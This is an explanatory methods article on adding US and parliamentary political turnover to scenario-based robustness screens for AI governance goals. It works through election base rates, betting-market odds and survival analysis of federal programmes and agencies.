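# Methods for building political turnover into AI governance robustness screens

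## What a robustness screen is and where political turnover enters

A robustness screen is a table for comparing policy goals when the future is uncertain. Each row is a goal, each column is a possible future, and each cell holds a score for how well the goal would do in that future. A selection rule then picks the goals that do reasonably well across the columns. Defence planners in the United States and flood planners in the Netherlands have long tested their plans against many futures in roughly this way. The method is newer in AI governance, which covers the laws, agreements and institutions that steer how people build and use AI.

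The columns in AI work are nearly always capability scenarios, which differ in how AI develops, for example how fast it advances and how hard it is to make safe. They seldom differ in who governs. Yet most of the goals in the rows depend on one government adopting them and later governments keeping them, and in the United States control of Congress can change every two years. Political turnover means a change in which party holds the presidency or a chamber of the legislature, or a large shift in seats between parties.

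### Why strategists compare goals across scenarios

Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that studies AI scenarios, argues that forecasts of what AI will do are too poor to support the simplest way of planning, which is to choose the goal that suits the forecast. Experts disagree widely, and their answers shift with the wording of the question. Trained forecasters have not done much better. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. In a later tournament, AI experts and proven forecasters debated extinction risk for months, but the two groups' estimates did not converge.

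*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, reports widely differing forecasts for advanced AI. In one large survey, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines, was 2116. Some leaders of AI companies expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people, within one to four years.

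Even a forecast that names the right kind of event can mislead. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) gives the example of the British government's risk register, which had an influenza pandemic at the top from 2008 to 2020. When a pandemic came, the preparations had not allowed for people spreading the virus without symptoms.

Forecasting is still useful. Sarma and colleagues regard trends in computing power and investment as fairly reliable signals, and recommend using forecasts to decide which scenarios to include as columns. Convergence Analysis concedes that few strategies work in every scenario, so a planner will often still have to judge which scenarios are likelier.

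### A small screen and three rules

The rows of a screen are usually what Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* calls intermediate goals: more specific than "reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe", less specific than a particular bill or project. That survey, sent to 229 people in late 2022, asked about 53 of them. Three are enough to show the mechanics:

- a government body able to test advanced AI systems ("testing")
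- a legal requirement to get a licence before training the largest systems ("licensing")
- an international agreement to halt the most advanced development ("halt")

The columns can be the nine scenarios in Convergence Analysis's grid, which crosses three timelines (business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, AGI in about 5) with three levels of difficulty in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. "Optimistic" means that alignment turns out to be easy, and "pessimistic" means that it may be insoluble. The scores below run from 0 to 10 and are purely illustrative.

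| Alignment and timeline | Testing | Licensing | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, business as usual | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Optimistic, 20 years | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Optimistic, 5 years | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Intermediate, business as usual | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Intermediate, 20 years | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Intermediate, 5 years | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Pessimistic, business as usual | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Pessimistic, 20 years | 5 | 6 | 10 |
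| Pessimistic, 5 years | 1 | 6 | 10 |

(The table is transposed to fit the page, with scenarios in rows and goals in columns.) Testing is useful and imposes little burden in most futures, but it is far too weak in the worst one. A halt gives up large benefits if alignment is easy, but it is the only strong protection if alignment is very hard. Licensing has middling results throughout the table.

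Which goal is most robust depends on the rule used to measure robustness. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) set out the main families of rules in *Robustness Metrics*. Below, f(x, s) is the score of goal x in scenario s.

- Good enough in most columns (satisficing): set a threshold t, count the scenarios in which f(x, s) ≥ t, and choose the goal with the highest count.
- Smallest maximum regret (minimax regret): the regret of goal x in scenario s is the best score any goal gets in s, minus f(x, s). Find each goal's largest regret and choose the goal for which it is smallest.
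- Highest expected value: give each scenario a probability p(s), add up p(s) × f(x, s) over all the scenarios, and choose the goal with the highest total.

With a threshold of 5 and equal probabilities, the three rules choose three different goals.

| Goal | Scenarios scoring 5 or more | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | **8 of 9** | 9 | 5.1 |
| Licensing | 4 of 9 | **4** | 4.9 |
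| Halt | 5 of 9 | 5 | **5.7** |

Testing wins under the first rule, which counts its one failure no more heavily than a narrow one. It does badly under the second rule because, with AGI in five years and very hard alignment, it scores 1 where a halt scores 10. Licensing is not the best goal in any scenario, but it wins on regret because it is never more than 4 points behind the best. The halt wins on expected value, but only for a planner who thinks all nine scenarios are equally likely. If business as usual gets half the probability, the other two timelines split the rest evenly, and the three difficulty levels remain equally likely, testing comes out ahead, 5.25 to 5.08.

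Minimax regret tends to appeal to people who distrust their own probabilities. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies it to climate policy. The paper works out the best policy under each of 100 versions of a climate-economy model, then finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all the versions. The rule favoured faster emissions cuts.

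A screen that assigns no probabilities to scenarios still weights them. Mengesha and colleagues note that when every scenario counts equally, the choice of scenarios becomes the weighting. US emergency planners once based their national list of capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so the list was skewed toward counterterrorism.

A claim that a goal is "robust" should name the rule used, because the rules can disagree in applied studies too. McPhail and colleagues tested a range of them on water supply in Adelaide, a regulated lake in Italy and flood defences on a hypothetical river modelled on the Rhine. They found that the agreement between rankings depended on the rules compared and on how the options performed. In AI, Mengesha and colleagues rated government capabilities against crisis scenarios and got nearly the same order under most of their five rules, with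 coordination between institutions near the top. The order changed under a rule that counted only capabilities that would stop a crisis outright, and institutional mobilisation qualified in just 4% of scenarios. The pilot covered 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings of each, so the agreement between most of the rules is encouraging but weak evidence.

### What published exercises vary

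Convergence Analysis reviewed several earlier exercises and listed their variables. Hua and Belfield, who studied whether European competition law would still work as AI developed, used three technical variables (the key inputs to progress, its speed, and what the systems can do) and two non-technical ones (how many actors develop AI, and whether they are companies or states, competing or cooperating). These five variables allow 486 combinations. Kilian and colleagues used 14 variables, including international governance, corporate governance, the region that leads in AI and the intensity of the race between rivals. Those 14 allow more than 15 million combinations. Neither list includes domestic party control.

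More recent work comes closer. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios that differ in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or many control development. In one ending, a newly elected US president promises to stamp out AI crime, but the scenario does not branch on the election's outcome.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, started with 25 candidate parameters, including the 2024 US presidential election, and cut the list to nine. It dropped the election as an "upstream" factor, one that mainly affects other things, such as export controls, the release of open models and the rivalry with China.

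Leaving out a parameter that works mainly through the others is reasonable when building scenarios about AI, because it would add little of its own. That reasoning is weaker for leaving elections out of a screen, because an election can change both which column the world ends up in and whether the goal in the row is law. No parameter for rivalry or open models captures the second effect.

Other exercises from 2025 and 2026 leave party control out as well:

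- Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, has six uncertainties: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. It does note that US policy moved from prioritising safety to a growth-first approach, but as background.
- *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, scores four scenarios against four risks: loss of control, misuse, war, and the lock-in of a bad regime. Its scenarios (a global halt, a US national project, light-touch regulation and mutual threats of sabotage) differ in what governments do, whichever party runs them.
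- Mengesha and colleagues vary features of the crisis, such as whether anyone intended it. They assume a "generically competent government" and say that real capacity needs a separate audit.

These exercises probably treat the government as fixed partly because they are made for officials, who see the government as the one making the choice. The Government Office for Science, for example, deliberately leaves British policy out of its scenarios so that departments can test their own policies against them.

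One recent work, *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026), does focus on turnover, using a mathematical model in which a new government inherits its predecessor's rules. It deals with governments' own use of AI in administration and does not compare goals across scenarios, so it cannot replace a screen with a political column. It is useful mainly for its implications for enforcement.

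### The American institutions involved

Americans elect a president every four years. They elect the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate every two years. The midterms, held halfway through a president's term, cannot remove the president, but they can give the other party control of one or both chambers of Congress, which produces divided government.

How much political turnover affects a policy depends on the policy's legal form, or instrument. A statute, a law enacted by Congress, normally needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, and most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Divided government therefore makes statutes harder to pass or repeal. An executive order, an instruction from the president to federal agencies, needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it alone, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's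 order on AI. Regulations fall between the two. Agencies write them under powers granted by statute, usually after inviting public comment, and generally have to repeat the process to withdraw them.

### Three points of entry

The scores in the small screen all assume that the goal is in place and working. Turnover can upset that assumption at three points.

Political turnover first enters a screen through adoption. There is some evidence that party matters here even when people agree about the technology. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which party affiliation shaped officials' policy preferences more than their expectations of AI's effects. Democrats were more favourable to a broad range of AI policies. But the gap in support for regulating AI halved in a single year, as support rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats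 and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. These were local officials, who do not write federal law, and the figures are now old. They are a reason to include party in a screen without assuming that each party's position will stay the same. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, calls AI a nonfactor in the 2024 presidential election and predicts that it will be the most important issue in 2028. If that is even partly right, positions could move much further.

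The policy must next survive until the danger arrives. A policy adopted in early 2027 against a danger that arrives in early 2032 has to get through the presidential election of 2028 and the midterms of 2030. Exposure to turnover therefore depends on timeline length, which is already an axis of the screen. A five-year timeline contains one or two presidential elections, while a 20-year timeline contains five. Sarma and colleagues list expertise, testing capacity and forums for international coordination as investments that pay off whenever advanced AI arrives. That claim is about technology, but a testing body that would be useful in 2045 still needs every Congress until then to fund it.

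A policy can also stay on the books while officials stop enforcing it, or follow its form while defeating its purpose. Formal survival (nobody has repealed the text) is then a poor guide to effective survival (the policy still does what it was meant to do). Peterson's model describes one way this could happen. Agencies that use AI to make decisions need clear, stable criteria for which decisions pass review. These criteria make open violations easy to catch, but a later government acting in bad faith can also use them to learn exactly what will pass. Beyond a certain point, stricter codification can therefore increase the danger. The result is theoretical, and Peterson's concern is an autocratic successor, which is much rarer than an ordinary change of party. Neglect, such as when an agency stops opening cases, can happen without one.

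Turnover can threaten policies already in force, but it can also open the way for a goal that the present government blocks. A screen that scores only what could pass today would reject such goals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* instead calls for the technical and legal means of halting AI development to be built in advance, in case the political will appears. Convergence Analysis likewise suggests that a robust plan may be a set of conditional strategies, one for each scenario. An election result could be one of the conditions, and drafting a bill two years early takes few resources.

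### Four ways to add turnover

Of the four methods, using base rates takes the least work. The planner calculates the share of past elections in which control of the presidency or a chamber passed to the other party, and uses this alternation rate as a first estimate for the next election. For a survival estimate, the planner uses the fate of past policies of the same legal form, such as statutes or executive orders, to estimate the chance that a new one will still be in force when it is needed. For election branches, the planner splits a scenario at the election date into one path for each possible result and scores the goal separately on each path. For a durability test, the planner judges whether a single policy would survive a government of the other party by considering, for instance, who benefits from it and who could undo it.

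## Estimating the chance that party control changes

The White House passed to the other party in 11 of the 19 presidential elections from 1952 through 2024, an alternation rate of 58%. The 1952 election is a sensible starting point because it was the first held after ratification of the Twenty-second Amendment, which stops anyone from being elected president more than twice.

The chance that party control changes has depended heavily on how long the governing party has been in office, which a planner would miss by putting 58% straight into a screen. The record is also so short that small decisions about what to count change the estimate a lot.

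### One term or more

From 1952 to 2020, parties that had held the White House for one term won the popular vote in 7 of 9 elections. Parties that had held it for two or more terms won in 3 of 9. The Democrats lost in 2024 after one term, which makes the one-term record 7 of 10.

If the question is who will run the government, the right thing to count is who took office, not who won the popular vote. The Electoral College, in which each state has a set number of votes, chooses the president, and the popular vote winner lost there in 2000 and 2016. Both times, that candidate came from a party that had held the presidency for two terms. By this count, long-serving parties kept the presidency in only one of nine elections, when George H. W. Bush won in 1988.

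| Governing party's time in office | Elections, 1952–2024 | Kept the presidency | Lost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One term | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Two or more terms | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| All | 19 | 8 | 11 |

The table tracks the party rather than the president. Gerald Ford in 1976 and George H. W. Bush in 1992 had each served one term or less when they lost, but both had succeeded a president of their own party. The political scientist Norpoth, who counts them the same way, argues that they had to answer for their predecessors' records as well as their own.

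Norpoth sees a cycle in these results. A statistical model of the vote since 1828 gave a full cycle of 5.2 terms, so a party could expect to hold the White House for about 2.6 terms in a row. Nearly three years ahead, the model forecast that the Republicans would win in 2016 with 51.4% of the two-party vote. They won the presidency but received fewer votes than the Democrats. Since then, the Republicans and then the Democrats have each lost the White House after a single term, which fits poorly with a regular cycle.

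A longer history can also weaken the pattern. The Monkey Cage's *Yes, the party in power tends to lose votes over time* (2016) found that the opposition won 6 of the 11 elections following a president's second term since 1876. Leaving out presidents who did not serve the full eight years gave 4 of 7, and so did leaving out elections in which a sitting vice president was the candidate. All three results are close to even, whereas the party in power lost eight of nine elections in the count since 1952.

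### Smoothing a short record

Raw fractions from so few elections are overconfident. If Bush had lost in 1988, the record would imply that a party can never win a third term. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss:

chance of keeping the office = (wins + 1) / (elections + 2)

For a party that has served one term, the estimated chance of keeping control is (7 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 67%, so the chance of a change is 33%. For a party that has served two or more terms, the estimated chance of keeping control is (1 + 1) / (9 + 2), or 18%, so the chance of a change is 82%.

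These numbers are still very rough. The rule amounts to treating every probability between 0 and 100% as equally plausible and then updating on the elections. This gives a 95% range for a change of party of 11% to 61% after one term, and 55% to 97% after two or more. The true uncertainty is wider, because the calculation assumes that every election in a group had the same underlying chance of a change, which is implausible for elections as different as those of 1956 and 2020.

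These estimates can change substantially after only a few elections. Before the 2020 election, parties that had held the presidency for one term had won 7 of 8 attempts to keep it, which gave a smoothed 20% chance of a change in party control. After the 2020 and 2024 elections, that estimate is 33%.

### Why time in office might matter

It would help to know what causes the pattern, because different causes imply different odds when the president cannot run again.

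A political scientist ran a survey experiment in early 2023 to separate the effect of incumbency from the factors that usually accompany it. The 3,351 Americans surveyed read about an invented presidential election from "many decades ago" and said how they would have voted. Some read about a candidate who had been president for the previous four years, others read about a candidate whose party had held the presidency for the previous eight, and a control group read nothing about incumbency. The experiment randomly varied the incumbent candidate's party and kept the economic and foreign policy background the same.

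Serving one term raised a candidate's support by an average of 5.6 percentage points over the control group. Candidates whose party had served two terms did 4.4 points worse than one-term presidents, but no worse than candidates in the control group. Some respondents may have favored one-term presidents simply because they thought a second term was normal. Of those asked, 56% agreed that presidents should get a second term, and 42% agreed that the other party should then have its turn.

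Actual votes since 1952 show a broadly similar pattern. Governing parties averaged 54.5% of the two-party vote after one term and 49% after two or more, though 49% is too close to half to be good evidence of a penalty. An invented election in a survey differs greatly from a real one, and 29% of respondents failed a check on what they had read. It is somewhat reassuring that the effects were larger among the most attentive respondents.

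*Incumbency Disadvantage in U.S. National Politics* (Chatterjee and Eyigungor, 2016) explains the pattern through policy inertia. In their model, two parties want different policies, but policy is hard to change, so a governing party gets its way only gradually. After a long spell in office, policy is close to what its supporters want and far from what the opposition's supporters want. A small move back would then help the opposition's supporters much more than it would hurt the governing party's. Opposition supporters therefore have a strong reason to vote with their party, while the governing party's supporters are more easily swayed by other things, such as the candidates' personalities.

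Congressional elections provide some support. Chatterjee and Eyigungor found that, in elections from 1954 to 2014, a party that had held the presidency for six years or more lost about 19 House seats and 7 Senate seats to the other party, which shifted the gap between the parties by about 38 and 14 seats. Controlling for economic growth barely changed the House result. The pattern fits their model, but it also fits simpler explanations, such as voters blaming the governing party for recent problems, or strong challengers waiting until a popular president has to leave.

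The survey result matters most for 2028. If the first-term bonus belongs to the president personally, a new nominee will not inherit it. Under the inertia model, the Republicans' shorter time in office should help them, since policy has had less time to move. This advantage would be smaller if they have moved policy quickly, because the model predicts an earlier backlash against parties that do.

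### Which past elections resemble 2028?

By the 2028 election the Republicans will have held the White House for one term, not counting Donald Trump's first, because Joe Biden's came in between. Counting terms alone puts them in the favourable group, but all seven parties that kept the presidency after one term ran the sitting president, and Trump cannot run again.

Grouping elections by whether the president was on the ballot gives a very different result. Draeger (2026) notes in *Democrats Gain Early Betting Market Edge for 2028* that since Herbert Hoover's victory in 1928, the president's party has won only one election without the president running, in 1988. There have been eight elections without the president running since 1952.

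| Elections since 1952 used as the comparison | Governing party kept the presidency | Smoothed chance of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Governing party had served one term | 7 of 10 | 33% |
| All elections | 8 of 19 | 57% |
| One term served and president not running | 0 of 1 | 67% |
| President not running | 1 of 8 | 80% |

Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. The 2028 election belongs to all four groups, and past elections are not enough to determine which one should count. The closest match, a governing party with one term in office and a new candidate, has only one postwar case, 2024. The 80% figure is not much more reliable, because in seven of its eight elections the governing party had been in office for at least two terms. Those seven elections can't be used to separate the effect of a new candidate from the effect of a long time in power.

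The survey experiment also had no group that read about a new candidate whose party had served only one term. Its results do suggest that such a candidate would start with little or no bonus or penalty. This favors a figure near the middle of the table, and 57%, the figure from all elections, is a reasonable choice. A screen should still test 33% and 80%.

A well-known successor might make the contest look more like a re-election, but that is uncertain too. *JD Vance and Marco Rubio Are Both Losing Ground in 2028 Race* (Stevenson, 2026) reported odds of about 44% in October 2026 that Vice President JD Vance would be the Republican nominee, days after he had acknowledged that he might not run. Sitting vice presidents have won only one of the five presidential elections they have contested since 1952.

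### Congress and the 2026 midterms

For the House, it is useful to distinguish midterms from presidential years. The president's party has lost House seats in 17 of the 19 midterms since 1954, all except 1998 and 2002. It held the House majority going into 11 of those midterms and lost it in seven. Since 1994, it has lost the majority in six of the seven midterms where it had one to defend. After smoothing, the chance of losing the majority is 78% based on the midterms since 1994 and 62% based on the whole period. The figure since 1994 is probably the better guide, because for most of the earlier decades the Democrats had House majorities too large for one bad election to overturn.

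Since 1956, the party opposing the president has kept its House majority in all eight midterms that it entered with one. In the 18 presidential-year elections over the same period, control of the House has never changed, and control of the Senate has changed three times. After smoothing, the presidential-year records give a 5% chance that control changes in the House and a 20% chance in the Senate.

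Chatterjee and Eyigungor found little sign of a separate midterm penalty once they allowed for time in office and the economy. Their estimate of the penalty, 11 seats in the gap between the parties, was not statistically significant. They also found that the timing of losses differed by party. House Democrats lost heavily within two years under Carter, Clinton and Obama, while House Republicans under Eisenhower, Nixon and George W. Bush mostly had their losses after six or eight. The 2026 election does not fit that Republican pattern very well, unless Trump's first term counts towards his years in office.

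Base rates nevertheless predicted this election correctly. *2026 House*, from the election forecasting newsletter Sabato's Crystal Ball, notes that history made the Democrats favourites to take the House as soon as Trump won in 2024. They took both chambers on 3 November 2026. ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) reports a gain of 45 House seats, compared with 40 in Trump's first midterm, and a new Senate majority of 56 seats out of 100. By 5 December the House total had reached 260, with two Louisiana seats still to be decided.

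Recent majorities of that size have not been secure. The Democrats won 258 House seats in 1992 and 257 in 2008, and each time they lost the House at the next midterm, under a new Democratic president. Losing seats can matter to a policy even when the majority survives, since it may make Congress more likely to end existing programmes.

Two parties and three institutions (the presidency, the House and the Senate) give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations of party control. The results for the three institutions are correlated, because the same national mood affects all of them and many voters choose one party for every office. Multiplying separate estimates for each institution therefore gives the wrong probabilities for the combinations.

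Prices on the *2026 Midterms* page of Polymarket, a betting exchange, show the size of the error. In September 2026, traders could bet on which party would control each chamber and on the four combined outcomes. The combined-outcome prices added up to 105%, so the table shows them scaled down to total 100%, beside the probabilities that multiplication would give.

| House and Senate after the midterms | Market probability | If the chambers were independent |
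|---|---|---|
| Democrats win both | 57% | 52% |
| Democratic House, Republican Senate | 30% | 36% |
| Republicans win both | 10% | 5% |
| Republican House, Democratic Senate | 2% | 7% |

Multiplying the two chambers' separate probabilities halves the estimated chance of Republicans holding both and more than triples the estimated chance of the most unusual split. These errors would matter a lot for a policy that needs one party to control everything, so any scenario tree that includes Congress should use the joint probabilities.

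### Current odds for 2028

Betting odds, in principle, take into account factors specific to the coming election that a base rate ignores, such as an unpopular war or a weak candidate. CryptoSlate's *Which party wins 2028 US Presidential Election?* (2026) has the most recent odds on the winning party, with Polymarket prices on 18 June of 58.5% for the Democrats and 40.5% for the Republicans. Scaling these to add up to 100% gives a 59% chance that party control changes.

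Earlier odds were similar. In April, IBTimes UK's *Democrats Surge to 61% Chance of Winning 2028 Election* (2026) reported 61% on the same exchange. In *2028 vision*, another exchange, Kalshi, gave the Democrats a 62% chance of winning the presidency and a 48% chance of winning the presidency and both chambers. By Kalshi's figures, if a Democrat wins the White House, the chance that the party also wins both chambers is about 77% (48 divided by 62).

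Draeger gives April prices for four of the eight combinations:

- 42% for Democratic control of all three institutions
- 18% for a Democratic president and House with a Republican Senate
- 16% for Republican control of all three
- 10% for a Republican president and Senate with a Democratic House

These prices imply at least a 44% chance of a Republican Senate, which is surely too high now. After the midterms, Republicans need a net gain of seven seats in 2028, or six if they also win the vice presidency, and they already hold 19 of the 35 seats at stake.

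The midterms should change the presidential odds much less. From 1954 to 2022, the president's party lost the House in six midterms and won the next presidential election after three of them, each time with the sitting president as its candidate.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on any of these prices. The June market had attracted only about $1.9 million in bets. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's study of midterm betting, *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026), found that 1% of accounts controlled 68% of the money on Polymarket. Draeger notes that markets hovered around 50–50 for most of the 2024 presidential race, so they were of little use at long range.

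A simple way to combine the two kinds of evidence is a weighted average:

combined chance = w × market odds + (1 − w) × base rate

The weight on the market odds, w, runs from 0 to 1 and should rise as the election approaches and more money enters the market. Two years out, equal weights seem reasonable. With a base rate of 57% and market odds of 59%, the combined chance of a change in 2028 is 58%. A base rate of 33% would lower it to 46%, and a base rate of 80% would raise it to 70%. A planner might therefore use 58% and check whether the ranking of goals stays the same between 46% and 70%.

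The 57% and 59% estimates are not independent, because traders know the history and their odds already reflect some version of the base rate. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Averaging them hedges between two imperfect estimates, but the fact that both favour a change doesn't mean the true chance must be higher than either.

### Several elections in a row

Most policies have to last through more than one election. If p₁ is the chance of a change at the next election, p₂ the chance at the one after it if the first brought no change, and so on, then:

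chance of at least one change = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The chance that the presidency changes party in 2028 is 58%. If the Republicans win that election, they will have held the presidency for two terms by 2032, so the chance of a change then is 82%. The chance of at least one change across the two elections is therefore 1 − 0.42 × 0.18, or 92%.

A planner who does not want to track time in office can use one rate throughout. The table uses this approach for three of the rates above.

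| Presidential elections before the policy is needed | 33% each time | 57% each time | 80% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 57% | 80% |
| 2 | 56% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 70% | 92% | 99% |
| 5 | 87% | 99% | over 99% |

The choice of reference class therefore matters mainly when the timeline is short. If artificial general intelligence is 20 years and five presidential elections away, a change of party is very likely even at the lowest rate. A planner working on that timeline can skip most of the argument about 2028 and assume that the other party will govern at some point.

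The chance of at least one change in party control is the right quantity for a policy that the first hostile president could cancel. If a policy instead depends on who is in office at a particular moment, the screen should use the chance that the other party holds the presidency then, because power can pass to that party and back again. With a 57% chance of a change at each election, the chance of at least one change over two elections is 82%, but the chance that the other party holds the presidency afterwards is only 49% (exactly one change: 2 × 0.57 × 0.43).

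For Congress, the later probabilities depend on who wins the presidency. Suppose a policy needs the House to stay Democratic until early 2032, through the 2028 and 2030 elections. The chance of losing the House in 2028 is about 5%. For 2030, the midterm record since 1994 gives a 78% chance of losing it if the president is a Democrat, and the eight safe midterms give 10% if the president is a Republican. Weighting these by the 58% chance of a Democratic president and the 42% chance of a Republican one gives 49% for 2030. The chance of at least one change is therefore 1 − 0.95 × 0.51, or about 52%. Electing a Democratic president in 2028 might do the most to help a Democratic policy, but it would also make losing the House in 2030 more likely.

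### Parliamentary systems

Where the government depends on the confidence of parliament and can call or face an early election, the number of elections before a given date is unknown, so counting changes in party control per year works better than counting them per election. In Britain, the party leading the government changed eight times between July 1945 and July 2024, or about 0.10 times a year. If changes arrive at a steady rate r, the chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−rt). At Britain's rate, that chance is 40% over five years and 64% over ten.

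A steady rate is only an approximation. The Monkey Cage cites evidence that governing parties outside the United States also lose votes the longer they are in power, so the rate should probably rise with time in office. Prime ministers who can choose the election date tend to pick one that suits them, so control is less likely to change at early elections called when their party is strong. In a coalition, a junior partner can leave and its ministry can pass to another party while the largest party stays in office. For AI policy, the party that holds the technology ministry may matter more than the prime minister's party, in which case a planner would need to count changes in which party holds that ministry.

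## How long laws and federal programmes last

New governments leave most of the laws they inherit in place. The chance that party control changes is therefore much higher than the chance that a given policy ends, and a screen needs an estimate of both. Political scientists have tracked American programmes, agencies and laws over decades to find out how many end and when.

### How survival analysis works

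Their methods come from medicine, where researchers study how long patients live after a diagnosis or an operation. For policies, the basic quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that a policy still in force at the start of a year ends during that year. The survival curve shows what share of the original policies is still in force after each year. If h₁ is the hazard in the first year, h₂ the hazard in the second, and so on, the share that survives t years is:

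S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

Many policies are still in force when the data end, so nobody knows how long they will last. Statisticians call these cases censored. Survival analysis includes them by counting each policy for as long as researchers could observe it. Treating censored policies as permanent would overstate how long policies last, and dropping them would understate it.

Suppose 100 policies start and 4 end in the first year, a hazard of 4%. Another 16 are censored, meaning they are so new that their data stop after one year. That leaves 80 to follow through the second year, and if 4 of those end, the hazard for that year is 5%. Estimated survival over two years is 0.96 × 0.95, or 91.2%. Counting the 16 as survivors would give 92%, and leaving them out would give 90.5%. The errors are small here, but they grow with the number of censored cases.

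If the hazard h is the same every year, the arithmetic becomes much simpler:

S(t) = e^(−ht)

half-life = ln 2 / h, or about 0.69 / h

A hazard of 5% a year gives a half-life of about 14 years. This is longer than 10 years (50% divided by 5%) because each year's 5% applies only to the laws or programmes that remain.

To find out what raises or lowers the hazard, researchers often use the Cox model:

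h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard at age t, each x is a factor such as a hostile president (1 if there is one, 0 if not), and each β measures that factor's effect. A β of 0.52 multiplies the hazard by e^0.52, or about 1.7. The baseline can rise or fall with age in any pattern, which helps because researchers seldom know the pattern in advance. However, the model estimates only ratios, so a planner who learns that a hostile president raises the hazard by 70% still needs a separate estimate of the hazard without one.

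### Federal programmes

The main source on programmes is *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010), which follows the 2,059 domestic programmes that the federal government created between 1971 and 2003. It counts deaths separately from restructurings, in which a programme continues in a changed form. In its first decade, a programme had a 4 to 5% chance each year of being restructured or dying. The annual chance of death alone was about 1%.

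At a constant rate of 4.5% a year, half of all programmes would change or die within about 15 years (0.69 / 0.045). At a constant 1% a year, half would die within about 69 years. The estimate depends heavily on whether a programme that changes counts as surviving. If Congress folds an AI testing programme into a larger department with a new mandate, the programme has survived by the second measure but perhaps not by the first.

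Both half-lives are rough because the formula assumes a constant hazard, while the actual hazard falls as programmes age. If the hazard of change or death were 4.5% a year for ten years and 2% a year after that (the 2% is invented), the half-life would be about 22 years rather than 15. The 69-year figure is less reliable still, because it applies a rate from programmes' first decade to a period much longer than the data cover.

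A falling hazard can have two causes. Programmes may become harder to end as they gain staff and supporters, or the weak ones may end first and leave the stronger ones behind. If half of all programmes have a fixed hazard of 10% and the other half a fixed hazard of 1%, the average hazard starts at 5.5%, falls to 3.6% after ten years and reaches 2.3% after twenty, though no individual programme has become safer. The distinction matters to planners because, if the second explanation is right, getting a badly designed policy through its first few years does little to improve its later chances of survival.

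At a constant hazard of 4.5% a year, about 41% of programmes would still be unchanged after 20 years (e^(−0.045 × 20)), and a falling hazard would leave more. So Berry and colleagues' remark that every programme can be expected to change within 20 years doesn't follow from their rates if taken literally. It would make sense as a statement about averages, since the average wait for an event with a 5% annual hazard is 1 / 0.05, or 20 years, but many programmes go much longer than that without changing.

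When the party that held the majority at the time a programme was created later lost ten percentage points of the seats in Congress, the programme's chance of ending roughly doubled. When that party gained ten points, the chance fell by 80%. The researchers found no clear effect from a change in the president's party after they accounted for seats. Berry and colleagues also found that the partisan make-up of Congress affected the size of programmes, so a hostile majority may cut the budget of a programme that it can't or doesn't want to end.

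The Democrats gained 45 House seats in the 2026 midterms, about 10% of the chamber. If the past relationship between seat gains and programme terminations holds, programmes that the Republicans created in 2025 and 2026 now have a 2% chance of being ended each year instead of 1%. About 96% of them would still survive the next two years, compared with 98% otherwise.

### Are agencies immortal?

Kaufman's 1976 study of agencies in the executive departments found that only 27 of the 421 agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973 had ended. This seemed to support a view many political scientists used to hold, that government agencies almost never end.

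Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that this sample was biased. It left out every agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973, which is where one would expect to find the short-lived ones. And an agency that got onto the list because it existed in 1973 could not have died before then. Lewis instead collected 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. (The paper gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%.)

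The 59% combines agencies that had existed for fifty years with others that were nearly new, so it is not a yearly rate. A yearly rate can be calculated from Lewis's data, which contain one observation for each year of each agency's life. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, contributed 23 observations between its creation in 1972 and its end in 1995. Dividing the 251 terminations by the total of 6,550 agency-years gives an average hazard of 3.8% a year, and a half-life of about 18 years.

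That is much higher than the death rate for programmes, partly because Lewis counted an agency as dead if it lost its name, its place in the government and part of its functions, even when the rest of its work continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for instance, it gave the remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. Losing an agency could still matter a lot for AI policy, because a testing body depends on specialised staff and on companies' willingness to share information with it, and it could lose both in a reorganisation.

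The table applies the constant-hazard formula to these rates.

| Event | Yearly hazard | Half-life | Escape it for 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme dies | 1% | 69 years | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| Programme dies, after a ten-point seat loss | 2% | 35 years | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| Agency ends | 3.8% | 18 years | 83% | 68% | 47% |
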